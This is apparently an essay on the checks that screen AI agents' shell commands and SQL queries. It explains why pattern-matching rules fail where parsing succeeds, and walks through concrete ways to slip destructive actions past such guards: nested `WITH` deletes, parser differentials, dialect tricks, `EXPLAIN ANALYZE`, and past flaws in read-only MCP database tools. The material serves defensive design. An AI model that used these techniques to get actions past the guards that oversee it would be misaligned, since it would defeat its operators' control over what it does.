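# Parsing versus pattern matching in guards on AI agents' actions: SQL, shell commands, URLs and file paths

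## What a guard reads and what an interpreter runs

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that carries out the actions the model proposes, such as editing a file, querying a database, fetching a web page or starting a program. The model produces only text, and other programs act on it. These programs include command shells, SQL databases, web servers and filesystems, and most are far older than language models. Because an agent can propose something harmful, developers place a check in front of these programs. The check reads each proposed action, then allows it, blocks it or asks a person for approval.

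The simplest check compares the characters of the proposed text with a list of safe or dangerous patterns. It takes little compute, and anyone can read the list. But a shell or a database divides the text into words and operators, works out how they nest, looks up what the names stand for, and acts on the result. A check that only compares characters can therefore approve text that makes the shell or database do something the check was not meant to allow.

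### From model output to effect

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to free disk space in a software project. The model writes a tool call, a structured record that names a tool (here the shell) and gives its argument (here the command `make clean`). Make is a program that runs steps listed in a project's Makefile, and "clean" is the usual name for the steps that delete files produced by earlier builds. The software around the model unpacks the record. It may run the tool itself or pass the call to an MCP server, a program that offers tools such as database access to agents through the Model Context Protocol.

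A payload is a piece of text on its way to an interpreter, the program that acts on it: a database, a shell, an HTTP client and server, or the operating system. The payload's effect is whatever changes when it runs, whether rows, files, processes or the state of a remote machine. For example, when the shell runs `make clean`, it starts Make, which reads the Makefile and starts a command that deletes files.

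The guard is the check that reads the proposed action before any of this happens. When the model requests a tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the program first runs hooks, which are checks that users supply. It then applies deny rules and ask rules, which hold even if a hook has approved the call, according to Anthropic's documentation. Because the program enforces these rules, an instruction in the prompt changes what the model attempts but not what Claude Code permits, Anthropic notes.

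Nearly every guard of this kind gives one of three verdicts, allow, ask or deny, though the names vary. The rules for Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI, use "allow", "prompt" and "forbidden", and the strictest matching rule applies. *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes a layer of checks for agents' actions, uses "allow", "review" and "block". Asking, also called escalating, sends the action to a person or a second judge. A guard fails closed if it refuses or escalates whatever it cannot read. Claude Code does this with its list of harmless read-only commands, requesting approval for any command that its analysis cannot fully parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters. A sandbox, by contrast, is a set of limits that the operating system places on a process regardless of the guard's verdict.

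A payload can be unsafe because of an ordinary mistake, such as when the agent is working in a different directory from the one it assumes, or is connected to the live database instead of the test copy. It can also be unsafe because of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the agent reads change what it does. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) lists repository files, build logs and issue trackers among the places from which such text can steer a coding agent's commands.

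An agent that makes an honest mistake mostly writes its commands in their usual form, so a rule that matches that form will catch a good share of them. An attacker, however, can choose a spelling that the rule doesn't match. According to Anthropic's documentation, a deny rule for a shell command covers the form that the model usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

### One rule, two wrong verdicts

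Honest mistakes also get past text rules. Suppose an agent must not delete files without a person's consent, and a guard enforces this policy by pattern matching, which means checking the raw characters of a payload by prefix, keyword, wildcard or regular expression. The Unix command for removing files is `rm`, so the rule escalates any command that contains `rm` followed by a space.

The command `make clean` contains no such letters, so the guard lets it run even though it deletes files. This is a false allow, meaning that the guard permits an action the policy forbids. A more careful agent might run `grep -n "rm " Makefile` to see what `make clean` would delete before running it. The guard stops this command although it only reads, which is a false alarm. It also stops `git commit -m "Confirm order totals"`, because "Confirm" ends in "rm".

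*Before the First Edit?* (2026) documents both faults in a working test harness. One of the harness's rules searches the text of shell commands for nine fixed strings to find commands that might change files. According to its description, the rule falsely matches some harmless commands and misses a write by an indirectly invoked helper when none of those strings appears in the text. A blunter rule in the same harness treats every shell command as a possible write, so it misses no write made through the shell but also flags every command that only reads.

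People usually respond by refining the pattern. Requiring a word boundary before `rm` stops the pattern from matching "Confirm", but it still matches the `grep` command, where `rm` is a separate word inside quotation marks. To allow that command, the guard has to split the payload into tokens, the1 units such as words and operators that the interpreter itself splits it into. The tokens here are `grep`, `-n`, the quoted text and `Makefile`, and a rule that checks the first token gives the right answer. The Codex rules work at about this level. Each rule is a list of elements, and each element must match the word at its position in the command.

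A list of tokens is flat, though, so it doesn't show how the parts of a payload nest. In `echo "Removed: $(rm -v notes.txt)"`, the shell runs the inner command first and inserts its output into the message. A flat list shows only an `echo` with one long argument. A parse tree, the nested structure that a language's grammar assigns to a payload, shows the `rm` as a second command inside that argument.

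The same target can also be spelled in several ways. `build`, `./build` and `build/` ordinarily refer to the same directory, so a rule that lists only one of them will miss the others. A guard can avoid this by reducing equivalent payloads to a canonical form, a single agreed spelling, before it compares them. *AgentTrust* does this before applying its text rules, rewriting variables, escape codes and aliases.

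A guard can also read a typed action instead of a string. A typed action is a record of an operation with named fields of fixed types, such as a verb (delete), a target (`/home/ana/shop/build`) and a scope (everything beneath the target). *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes a guard that decides on records like this. Either a separate component translates a command string into a record, or the agent submits the record directly and no shell syntax enters into the decision. The two routes differ considerably, because a translation can go wrong in every way that a guard's own parsing can.

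None of this helps with `make clean`. Every parser will read those two plain words correctly, but the commands that delete files are in the Makefile.

### What a regular expression cannot count

Part of the trouble with patterns is mathematical, because a regular expression in the formal sense cannot check whether brackets balance. It describes a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. A finite automaton is a machine that reads one character at a time and has a fixed number of states, and its only record of what it has read is its current state. Suppose it has *k* states. It could have read any number of opening brackets from 0 to *k*, which is *k* + 1 possible counts, so two different counts, *i* and a larger *j*, must leave it in the same state. From there on it treats them alike. If it accepts *i* opening brackets followed by *i* closing ones, as it should, then it also accepts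 *j* opening brackets followed by *i* closing ones, which do not balance.

A program can match nested brackets by using a stack, a memory that grows with the input. It adds a mark to the stack at each opening bracket and removes one at each closing bracket. Grammars that need this much memory are called context-free, and they are one level above regular grammars in the Chomsky hierarchy. SQL queries can contain other queries, and shell commands can contain other commands, to any depth.

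A finite automaton can still handle nested text, at least in principle, if the guard refuses everything nested more deeply than some fixed number *d*. With one kind of bracket it needs a state for each depth, and with *b* kinds it needs one for each possible stack, which is more than *b* to the power *d* states. The common remark that "a regex cannot parse nested text" is true of regular expressions in the mathematical sense, but the ones programmers write are often not regular. PCRE, a widely used library, lets a pattern call itself, and a short self-calling pattern can match brackets nested as deeply as memory allows. The .NET languages provide a stack through a different mechanism. Other engines, such as Google's RE2, leave these extensions out so that matching time stays proportional to the length of the text.

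A research programme called language-theoretic security, or LangSec, started from the formal limit. In December 2011, *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, argued that software should treat its inputs as a formal language and recognise them with a parser strong enough for that language. One of its examples was SQL. Developers habitually screened SQL inputs with regular expressions, which were too weak to validate the language even when it was context-free. The paper added that the `WITH RECURSIVE` clause has since made SQL Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation, so validating it in general is hopeless.

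That last step conflates parsing a query with predicting what it will do. In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, a technical report from the month before, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) observe that PostgreSQL, SQLite and MySQL all parse SQL with deterministic context-free grammars. A parser builds the tree of a recursive query as readily as any other, but no algorithm can determine for every query what it will compute and whether it will ever finish. In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, a 2016 taxonomy of input-handling errors, Momot, Bratus and colleagues treat excessive power in what an input can express as a problem related to complex syntax but distinct from it. A guard may therefore be able to determine a payload's structure even when it cannot determine the consequences of running it.

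LangSec also addresses a slightly different problem from a guard's, because its parsers decide whether an input is valid. An agent's unwanted query is usually valid. For example, `DELETE FROM orders` is valid SQL, and the database will run it. The technical report comes close to this point when it describes SQL injection, in which an attacker's input changes a program's query, as a case where the query is valid for the database in isolation but not for the database's role in a larger application. A guard on an agent has to identify which valid payload it has received, so the parser output it needs is the parse tree.

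### The second reading

A guard with a full parser, including a stack and a complete grammar, can still misread a command. For example, `test -d build || mkdir build && make` is a common way to create a directory if it is missing and then compile the project. In C and its many descendants, "and" binds more tightly than "or", so a parser that follows this convention groups the line as `test -d build || (mkdir build && make)`. Under that grouping, nothing else runs if the directory already exists. The shell gives the two operators equal precedence and groups from the left, so it runs `make` in that case too. Both parsers accept the same strings and divide them into the same tokens, but they build different trees.

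A case like this, in which the guard and the interpreter parse the same text differently, is called a parser differential. It is a deeper fault than the weakness of regular expressions, because replacing them with a stronger parser does not remove it. Li formalises the usual design of shell guards as a function that parses a string, decides from the result whether to allow it and, if so, passes the original string to a shell, which parses it again. In tests, differences between the two parses affected production coding agents.

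The idea dates back at least to January 1998, when *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) examined network intrusion detection systems, which copy passing traffic and search it for signs of attack. Most of them looked for telltale substrings, such as the name of a vulnerable script in a request to a web server. To do so, a monitor has to reassemble packets into the same text as the receiving machine, so it has to predict how that machine will behave. If the monitor keeps a packet that the receiver throws away, for instance because of a bad checksum, the receiver may end up with "ATTACK" and the monitor with "ATXTACK", where a search for "ATTACK" finds nothing. Ptacek and Newsham called this insertion. They used "evasion" for the opposite case, in which the monitor discards a packet that the receiver keeps.

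Making a monitor stricter leaves it less vulnerable to insertion but more vulnerable to evasion, and making it more lenient does the reverse. No level of strictness is safe, because both attacks exploit disagreement between the monitor and the receiver. The monitor can't always tell from the traffic alone how the receiver will interpret it. When fragments of a packet overlapped, Windows NT 4.0 kept the older data, while Linux in some cases took the newer, so the same packets produced different text on different receivers. Ptacek and Newsham called a question ambiguous when the monitor needs a second source of information to settle it. They listed nine such ambiguities, which depended on the layout of the network or on the receiver's configuration and operating system. All of their attacks worked on all four of the products they tested, which were among the most popular of the day.

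Unlike those monitors, a guard on an agent stands in the path of the action and can hold it back until the check is finished. The monitors were outside the path of the traffic, so an attacker who crashed one could keep using the network unmonitored, a weakness termed "fail-open" in the paper. It may also be possible to tell the guard exactly which shell or database will run the payload. But shell and SQL are much richer languages than packet headers, so there are far more ways for two programs to interpret the same input differently.

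LangSec researchers treated the 1998 paper as an early example of the problem they study and turned its finding into a method. Their parse tree differential analysis feeds the same input to two implementations and compares the resulting trees. Any difference indicates a possible vulnerability. They used it on the certificates that identify websites and found that browsers and libraries read a certificate with several names differently. OpenSSL took only the first name, while Firefox accepted all of them, so a certificate authority could check one name and a browser could accept another. Momot and colleagues add the "Master Key" bugs in Android. The component that verified an app's signature and the component that installed the app, one written in Java and the other in C++, read the contents of the same archive differently, so an attacker could install something the verifier had not approved.

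No algorithm can decide whether any two context-free grammars describe the same language, so there is no general way to prove in advance that two parsers agree. An algorithm does exist for deterministic context-free grammars, which is the main reason LangSec advises designers to stay within that class. Momot and colleagues call the undecidability of the general case a leading root cause of parser differentials, which seems too strong. It explains why no general test can find every disagreement, but the Android bugs arose because two groups of people wrote separate parsers for one format. A guard also needs more than agreement on the language. In the `make` example, the two grammars accept the same strings but differ on what to run. Android's developers eventually used the same parser for the package data on both sides, which removed the second reading.

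### Text, structure and effect

Whoever writes a rule for a guard is asking something about the payload, and much depends on what kind of question it is. The policy on deletions could turn into any of these:

| The question is about | Example | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Does the payload contain `rm` and a space? | The characters |
| Structure | Does any command in the payload, at any depth, have the name `rm`? | A parse tree that matches the interpreter's own, for the same dialect and version |
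| Effect | Will any file disappear? | The tree, together with everything that the payload refers to or sets in motion, as it stands when the payload runs |

Checking the text of a command is enough when the policy is about text, such as a rule that a particular access key must not appear or that very long commands go to a person. Problems arise when somebody writes a policy about effects as a rule about text because that is the kind of rule the software offers. "Do not delete files" becomes "do not write `rm`", and this substitution causes both the false allow and the false alarm above. *AgentTrust* reports a small test of whether adding more rules helps. A hand-written pack of rules for cloud commands improved results in the categories that depend on wording, but changed them by zero percentage points in the categories that depend on meaning. One rule pack in one system does not prove much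 by itself, but the result is to be expected, since more patterns supply no new evidence about effects.

The structure of a query or command is often a good guide to its effect. A query whose tree contains only a `SELECT` usually changes nothing, and a command named `rm` usually deletes something. How reliable these inferences are varies a great deal between interpreters. Jing uses two conditions that measure this well: the same effect in different spellings must get the same verdict, and the same spelling with different effects must get different verdicts. Parsing and canonical forms help meet the first condition but cannot help with the second. In one project `make clean` deletes temporary files, while in another the identical payload also empties a folder of test data that took a week to collect.

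For the second condition, a guard has to look beyond the payload, at the Makefile, the directory that a name currently leads to, or the triggers that a database fires when a row changes. Some of this evidence goes stale because another process may change a file between the check and the run, so Jing insists that any reading of a live filesystem include a record of the state it was taken in. The guard may have no access to other evidence, such as the code behind a remote server's address. When the payload starts a program of arbitrary power, Rice's theorem applies: no algorithm can decide, for every program, any non-trivial question about what the program does. A guard faced with such a payload can escalate it, refuse it, or let it run inside a sandbox, where the limits hold even if nobody predicted the effect.

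## SQL: what a rule can decide from the text and from the parse tree

An agent usually writes its database requests in SQL, the language most databases use to read and change data. A SQL query has verbs, such as `SELECT` for reading rows and `DELETE` for removing them. A query that begins with one verb can contain another deep inside it, and the same words can appear as data in a product name or a support ticket. Whether a guard can tell these cases apart depends on how much of the database's parsing it repeats.

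### How a database reads a query

PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, processes a query in stages. A lexer first splits the text into tokens: keywords, names, constants and operators. It turns a quoted string into a single token, whatever words the string contains, and discards comments. A parser then arranges the tokens in a tree. According to PostgreSQL's manual, the parser uses only fixed rules of syntax and looks nothing up in the system catalogues, which record the database's tables, functions and triggers. At this stage `sessions` is only a name, which may or may not belong to a table.

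The next stage works out which tables, functions and operators the names in the query refer to. A rewriter then applies rules stored in the catalogues. It is best known for handling views, which are saved queries that can be used like tables. According to an early edition of the manual, it turns a query on a view into a query on the underlying tables. A planner estimates how long different ways of fetching the rows would take, such as reading the whole table or using an index, and picks the one it expects to be fastest. Finally, an executor runs the plan and, if the plan changes rows, fires any triggers, which are functions that someone has attached to such changes.

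A guard that has only the SQL text can lex and parse it, but it needs a database connection to repeat the later stages.

Some systems apply a policy while the model is still writing the query. *GRID* (2026) describes a generator that blocks, at each step, every continuation that would break the SQL grammar or the policy for the user's role, so the model cannot write `delete` as a verb for a read-only role. This works for verbs, but *GRID* includes a proof that no left-to-right filter of this kind, built on a context-free grammar, can enforce access rules on individual columns. Word order is probably part of the difficulty, because SQL puts the columns before the tables. When the model writes `salary`, the text doesn't yet show which table the column belongs to. *GRID* leaves column rules to a check on the finished, parsed query.

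### Four queries and three rules

Suppose an online shop keeps its visitors' sessions in a table with 40,000 rows. Every row has an expiry time, and 1,200 of the sessions have expired. The shop lets its agent read anything and delete expired sessions, but any other change needs a person's approval.

The shop could enforce this with a list of forbidden verbs. *AgentNLQ* (2026), which describes an agent that turns plain-language questions into SQL, gives such a list for an agent that must never change data: insert, update, delete, merge, create, alter, drop, truncate and replace. A developer can check the raw text or the parse tree against a list like this. In the table below, the keyword rule escalates any query whose text contains one of the nine words. The "starts with `SELECT`" rule allows any query whose first word is `SELECT` and escalates the rest. The tree rule allows a query only if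 every part of its parse tree is on a list of read-only constructs.

| Query | Effect | Policy | Keyword rule | Starts with `SELECT` | Tree rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT user_id FROM sessions WHERE last_search LIKE '%drop table%'` | Reads | Allow | Ask (false alarm) | Allow | Allow |
| `WITH gone AS (DELETE FROM sessions RETURNING user_id) SELECT count(*) FROM gone` | Deletes 40,000 rows | Ask | Ask | Ask, but a false allow if the rule also accepts `WITH` | Ask |
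| `DELETE FROM sessions WHERE expires_at < now() OR expires_at IS NOT NULL` | Deletes 40,000 rows | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| `DELETE FROM sessions WHERE expires_at < now()` | Deletes 1,200 rows | Allow | Ask (false alarm) | Ask (false alarm) | Ask (false alarm) |

An agent might search for the text "drop table" to find out whether anyone has attacked the shop through its search box. The keyword rule blocks this query because the characters match, although the database treats them as data. *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (Su and Wassermann, 2006) uses almost the same example, in which the text `DROP TABLE employee` can be a statement or the contents of a string, and the whole query is needed to tell which. The word "replace" causes false alarms too, because it is also the name of a common function for editing text.

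The "starts with `SELECT`" rule does as well as the tree rule on these four queries, but partly by luck. It stops the `WITH` query because of its first word, so it would also stop any harmless `WITH` query. Analysts constantly use `WITH` clauses in ordinary reports to name an intermediate result for the rest of the query to use. Somebody will soon add `WITH` to the accepted first words, and the rule will then let the agent empty the table.

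PostgreSQL extends standard SQL by allowing statements inside a `WITH` clause to change data, including deleting it. It doesn't allow data changes in ordinary subqueries. Tom Lane (2024) explained the difference in *Re: Question on doc for RETURNING clause*, a message to PostgreSQL's documentation list. It is often unclear when or how many times a subquery will run, whereas the rules for `WITH` are strict enough for the database to require exactly one run.

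The `DELETE` with the `OR` is an ordinary mistake. An agent trying to skip rows without an expiry time should use `AND`. With `OR`, the condition matches every row that has an expiry time, which is every row in this table, so the statement deletes them all.

The tree rule is wrong only about the clean-up of expired sessions. The shop can fix this by accepting one exact tree, a `DELETE` on `sessions` with the condition `expires_at < now()` and nothing more. The rule then gives the right result on all four queries, but it raises a false alarm whenever the agent writes the same condition differently, for example as `now() > expires_at`. The more obvious fix, accepting any `DELETE` that has a `WHERE` clause, would be worse than no change because it would also allow the slip that deletes all 40,000 rows.

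### The tree rule in full

In pseudocode, the rule for reading queries looks like this:

```
ACCEPTED  = { SelectStmt, WithClause, CommonTableExpr, RangeVar,
              JoinExpr, ResTarget, ColumnRef, A_Const, A_Expr,
              BoolExpr, NullTest, FuncCall,
              ... other types that reading queries need }
FUNCTIONS = { count, sum, min, max, now, lower, ... }

judge(text):
    tree = parse(text)      # libpg_query, same major version as the server
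    if parsing failed:
        return ASK
    if tree does not hold exactly one statement:
        return ASK
    for each node in tree, at every depth:
        if type(node) is not in ACCEPTED:
            return ASK
        if type(node) is FuncCall and name(node) is not in FUNCTIONS:
            return ASK
    return ALLOW
```

The choice of parser matters most here. libpg_query is a library that contains PostgreSQL's own parser, taken from the server's source code, so other programs can parse queries without running a database. The company that develops it, pganalyze, numbers releases after the server's, and T2 Linux's *libpg_query* page lists version 18.0.0. RubyDoc.info's *pg_query*, the documentation for the Ruby version, calls this approach "slightly crazy" but the only reliable way to parse every valid PostgreSQL query. The library can still differ slightly from the server. An older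 release was patched to accept question marks in place of constants, so it could parse some text that the server would reject. That difference does little harm, since the server won't run what it can't parse.

The check for a single statement is needed because one string can hold several, separated by semicolons. The npm package *@pgql/parse*, a wrapper for JavaScript, therefore returns a list of trees, one for each statement. A guard that counted semicolons in the text would wrongly include any inside a quoted string.

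The rule walks every node because the top node doesn't always show what the query does. The `WITH` query above has a `SelectStmt` at the top, with the `DeleteStmt` beneath it, inside the definition of `gone`. In PostgreSQL, `SELECT * INTO backup FROM sessions` also has a `SelectStmt` at the top, although it creates a new table. The parser records the `INTO` part as an `IntoClause` node, and the rule escalates the query because that node type isn't on the accepted list.

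A list of accepted types also survives upgrades better than a list of forbidden ones. An older edition of PostgreSQL's *WITH Queries (Common Table Expressions)* names three verbs that can change data inside a `WITH` clause: `INSERT`, `UPDATE` and `DELETE`. In January 2024 someone asked whether `MERGE`, which combines the three, was allowed there too, and Lane replied that it wasn't yet but a patch was probably coming. The version 18 manual, in begriffs' copy of the chapter, includes `MERGE`. A guard that searched for the three older verbs would have gone wrong after the upgrade with no change to its own code, while one with a list of accepted types would have escalated `MERGE` until somebody reviewed it.

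### A parser for the wrong dialect

Few databases come with a library like libpg_query, and developers who support several databases often prefer one general parser for all of them. SQL has a standard, but every database departs from it in its own dialect. In *Dialect-Agnostic SQL Parsing via LLM-Based Segmentation*, An, Mahathevan and Rigger (2026) tested how well parsers handle these dialects, using `SELECT` queries from the test suites of eight databases. In one test, they parsed each query, printed the tree as SQL, then parsed and printed that SQL again to see whether the text stayed the same. SQLGlot, a popular parser that supports more than 30 dialects, passed on 87.99% of the PostgreSQL queries when set to the PostgreSQL dialect. pglast, which is built on libpg_query, passed on all the PostgreSQL queries but only 47% of the ClickHouse queries.

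A second test, on the PostgreSQL queries, compared the contents of the trees. SQLGlot's list of tables agreed with pglast's for 79.37% of the queries. That is more than eight percentage points below its score on the first test, so a fair number of queries must have passed the parse-and-print cycle but produced a different list of tables. Some of the differences may be harmless variations in how the two parsers record a table, but anyone writing a guard whose rules depend on which tables a query touches would need to know which differences are harmless.

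Test suites deliberately exercise rare features, so an agent's everyday queries would probably fail less often. An and colleagues found that nearly all of SQLGlot's failures in the parse-and-print test were outright parsing errors. A guard that fails closed turns those errors into false alarms, which are a nuisance but not dangerous.

A query is dangerous when both parsers accept it but read it differently. For example, the operator `||` normally means "or" in MySQL but joins two strings in PostgreSQL and SQLite. PostgreSQL and SQLite also give it different precedence, so `3 * 2 || '7'` is true in MySQL, 81 in SQLite and 67 in PostgreSQL. SQLGlot gives the operator the lowest precedence in every dialect, which is wrong for SQLite. Suppose a guard accepts a `DELETE` only if its condition contains no "or". If it parses MySQL queries with PostgreSQL's grammar, it will read `||` as string joining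 and let the "or" through.

Databases also differ in how they treat quotation marks. *Dial* (2026), which describes a system for generating SQL in a chosen dialect, lists the quoting of names among the typical differences. In PostgreSQL, double quotes mark a name, so `SELECT "password" FROM users` returns every user's password. MySQL ordinarily treats double quotes as marking a string, so the same query returns the word "password" once for each user. A rule that protects the password column will block the harmless MySQL query if it reads it as PostgreSQL, and allow the harmful PostgreSQL query if it reads it as MySQL. MySQL settings can also change the meaning of both `||` and double quotes, so a guard that knows the product and version can still misread a query if somebody has changed the settings. MySQL also executes the contents of one special form of comment, which a general parser may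 discard.

An and colleagues built a parser that tries a standard grammar first and asks a language model to split up whatever the grammar can't handle. Across the eight databases, it passed the parse-and-print test on 96.37% of queries on average. But it took 3.67 seconds per query, and they describe it as a best-effort method and leave uses where correctness is critical to future work. The method is awkward for a guard because it relies on the model's judgement for exactly those parts of a query where the dialects differ.

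### Parse trees against SQL injection

In the mid-2000s, researchers used parse trees to block SQL injection through web forms, where a website's program pastes what the user types into its own query. *Using Parse Tree Validation to Prevent SQL Injection Attacks* (Buehrer, Weide and Sivilotti, 2005) describes a check called SQLGuard. The website's programmer writes a query with gaps for the user's text. SQLGuard parses the query twice, once with the gaps empty and once with the text filled in, and compares the trees. An ordinary user name fills one leaf, so the trees match. If the text contains SQL, the second tree has extra branches, and SQLGuard rejects the query. SQLGuard keeps comments as nodes in the tree, because an attacker could otherwise imitate the original query's structure and comment out the rest.

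Su and Wassermann define a query as an attack if it parses but some piece of user input in it does not form a complete subtree of a kind that the programmer permits. In their example, a page looks up a customer's saved cards using a condition that ends in `AND cardtype=` followed by the user's input. The input `2` is a number, so it forms a single leaf of the parse tree. The input `2 OR 1=1` makes the page return everybody's cards. Because `AND` binds more tightly than `OR`, the grammar attaches the `2` to the comparison on its left and puts `1=1` on a separate branch, so no subtree contains exactly the input.

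Their tool, SQLCheck, builds the definition into the grammar. It places a marker at each end of every input and adds grammar rules that permit a pair of markers only around an allowed kind of node, so an attack fails to parse. They tested SQLCheck on five web applications, each written in two programming languages. For each language, it blocked all 18,424 attack requests and let through all 3,824 legitimate ones. The attack requests came from an independent research group, which had not designed them to defeat SQLCheck. Halfond (2006) placed SQLCheck and SQLGuard among the three most accurate injection detectors it compared.

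Both tools were also fast, so speed is a poor reason to choose pattern matching over parsing in a guard. SQLGuard added 1 to 3 milliseconds to a query on a 733 MHz server, and SQLCheck took about 3. Parsing time grows in proportion to query length for the kind of grammar SQLCheck used.

Neither tool would help with an agent, though, because both depend on a programmer who has already fixed the shape of the query. Buehrer and colleagues pointed out that a program that deliberately accepts SQL from its users cannot, by definition, suffer injection. The only example they could think of was a website for learning SQL, and they knew of no real application that took SQL directly from its users. An agent with a database tool is such an application. It writes the whole query, so there is no earlier tree to compare with the result. Su and Wassermann assumed that the programmer's part of the query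 was correct. If a programmer mistakenly wrote a query that drops a needed table, their definition would not count it as an attack. A guard on an agent has to catch that kind of mistake.

A developer can partly restore the older situation by approving a set of query shapes and letting the agent fill in the values. The libpg_query wrappers have one function that replaces a query's constants with placeholders and another that computes a fingerprint, which is the same for all queries that differ only in their constants. But constants matter more here than they did on a website. `DELETE FROM sessions WHERE expires_at < '2026-10-01'` and the same query with `'2062-10-01'` have the same shape, but the second, with two digits swapped, deletes every row in the table. The guard therefore also needs rules for the values, such as one that rejects future dates.

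### What the tree leaves open

Even a perfect parse tree contains names and conditions whose meaning depends on the database. When a query refers to `sessions` without its schema (a named group of tables), PostgreSQL searches a list of schemas called the search path and uses the first match. The tree is also the same whether the agent is connected to the live shop or the test copy, so the guard can't tell from the tree that the agent has confused the two. The guard can look up which table a name refers to in the database's catalogue, but it has to use the connection that will run the query, because another connection may have a different search path.

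Functions are a bigger gap. `SELECT close_account(user_id) FROM sessions` has the tree of an ordinary report, but the function it calls may close every visitor's account. PostgreSQL's catalogue labels each function. According to the manual, any function with side effects must be labelled `VOLATILE`, and one labelled `IMMUTABLE` cannot modify the database. A guard could therefore look up each function and escalate the volatile ones. The label is only moderately reliable. The guard would escalate some harmless functions, such as `random()`, which is volatile although it changes nothing of consequence. It could also miss harmful ones, because the function's author chooses the label and may choose wrongly. The short list of function names in the pseudocode is stricter, but it still assumes that `count` is the built-in function and not one of the same name earlier in the search path. Operators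 have the same weakness, since PostgreSQL implements them as functions and lets users define new ones.

Views are easier to deal with. The catalogue shows whether a name belongs to a view and stores the view's definition, so the guard can run the tree rule on that definition too. The catalogue also lists the triggers on a table and the foreign keys that point to it. A foreign key links the rows of one table to those of another, and its owner can set it to cascade, so that deleting a row also deletes the rows linked to it. If the shop has 9,000 saved shopping carts linked to expired sessions by such a key, the permitted clean-up deletes 1,200 sessions and all 9,000 carts, even though carts don't appear in the query. A guard can find the cascade in the catalogue, but a trigger is harder to check because it calls a function, which can do almost anything.

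Buehrer and colleagues warned that always-true conditions in a `WHERE` clause are hard to spot, because SQL has so many functions and operators that looking for an equals sign, or for two identical values, is not enough. The difficulty is partly mathematical, since a condition can express any formula of propositional logic. Deciding whether such a formula is always true is coNP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. A condition can also match every row in a table without being always true as a matter of logic. For example, `created_at > '2000-01-01'` is true of every session in a shop that opened in 2015.

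A policy about deletions usually depends on how many rows will be deleted, which the planner can estimate using information that the parse tree lacks. PostgreSQL's `EXPLAIN` command shows a query's plan, with an estimated number of rows for each step, without running the query. In an example in begriffs' copy of the manual, the estimate for a query without a `WHERE` clause on a table of 10,000 rows is 10,000. With up-to-date statistics, the estimate for the shop's clean-up should be close to 1,200. For the version with the stray `OR`, it should be close to 40,000, because the statistics record that no expiry times are missing. A rule that escalates any deletion estimated at more than 2,000 rows would escalate only the second, without any analysis of the conditions. The guard has to read the estimate for the scan that finds the rows, because PostgreSQL shows zero for the delete step above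 it, which returns no rows.

The estimate can be badly wrong, because the planner generally combines conditions as if they were unrelated. Suppose the table also has a `status` column, and the agent deletes rows where `expires_at < now() AND status = 'expired'`. Each condition holds for 1,200 of the 40,000 rows, or 3%. The planner multiplies 3% by 3% and estimates that the query will delete 0.09% of the table, or 36 rows. But both conditions match the same rows, so the query deletes 1,200. The planner would be off by the same factor on a deletion that should have gone to a person. The estimate also leaves out rows deleted by a cascade.

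To get an exact row count, a guard can first run a `SELECT count(*)` with the condition from the parse tree. This requires an extra pass through the data, and other users may change the table before the deletion runs. The query also runs any function that the condition calls, so it is safe only after the guard has checked those functions.

`EXPLAIN ANALYZE` executes the statement, though an agent looking for the true number could easily mistake it for a dry run. The PostgreSQL manual warns about this and recommends wrapping the statement in a transaction that ends in `ROLLBACK`, which restores the rows but can't undo an email that a function has sent. A guard that accepts every query starting with `EXPLAIN` will let `EXPLAIN ANALYZE DELETE FROM sessions` through, whereas the tree rule finds the `DeleteStmt` inside.

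The catalogue and the planner help little when a query builds another query as it runs. PostgreSQL's built-in function `query_to_xml` takes a query as a string, runs it and returns the result as XML. Buehrer and colleagues describe two similar procedures in Microsoft's SQL Server. One passes a string to the operating system's command shell, and the other runs a string as a query and saves the result as a web page. Each of these appears in the parse tree as a call with a string argument, and the lexer turns the whole string into one token. In Halfond's comparison, stored procedures, which are programs kept inside the database, also caused problems for injection detectors.

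A guard can refuse such functions by name, and it can also parse the query string if it is a constant. But a function may build its query from the contents of a table. The query text then does not exist until the function runs, so the guard cannot check it beforehand. The database still checks the query against the privileges of the account it runs under.

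## Read-only database tools for agents

Developers who connect an agent to a database often want it only to read data, so they install an MCP server with a read-only tool. Security researchers have found that several of these tools allow much more than reading. The five tools in the table check SQL statements in different ways, from looking at the first word to parsing the whole statement.

| Tool | What it checked | What the database could still run | Made public | Fix |
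|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExecuteAutomation's database server | Whether the text began with "select" | Further statements, and functions with side effects | 16 September 2025 | No fixed version listed |
| ProxySQL's `run_sql_readonly` | The first keyword, and a list of forbidden substrings | A second statement, such as one that renames a table | 19 June 2026 | 4.0.9 or 3.0.9 (sources differ) |
| AWS Labs' PostgreSQL server | A list of forbidden constructs | Changes to data and, in some set-ups, operating system commands | 4 and 9 September 2026 | 1.1.7 |
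| Postgres MCP Pro | The parse tree, against a list of what to accept | Functions that read files on the database's machine | 4 September 2026 | Awaiting review on 5 September 2026 |
| PostgreSQL reference server | Nothing in the text; it ran each query in a read-only transaction | Anything the account could do, once the payload had ended the transaction | 21 August 2025 | In the source code and a fork, but not in the published package |

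### Checks on the first word

ExecuteAutomation's server trimmed the query, converted it to lower case and checked whether it started with "select". *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, gives two reasons why this check fails. The server's PostgreSQL driver accepts several statements in one string, so only the first had to be a `SELECT`. A single `SELECT` can also call a function with side effects, such as PostgreSQL's built-in function for terminating another connection. According to the entry, the researcher Liran Tal used the read-only tool to find a long-running query and then stop it.

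A well-meaning agent could easily do the same. If someone asks it why the shop's website is slow, it may find a query that has been running for an hour and end it, without realising it was the monthly stock count.

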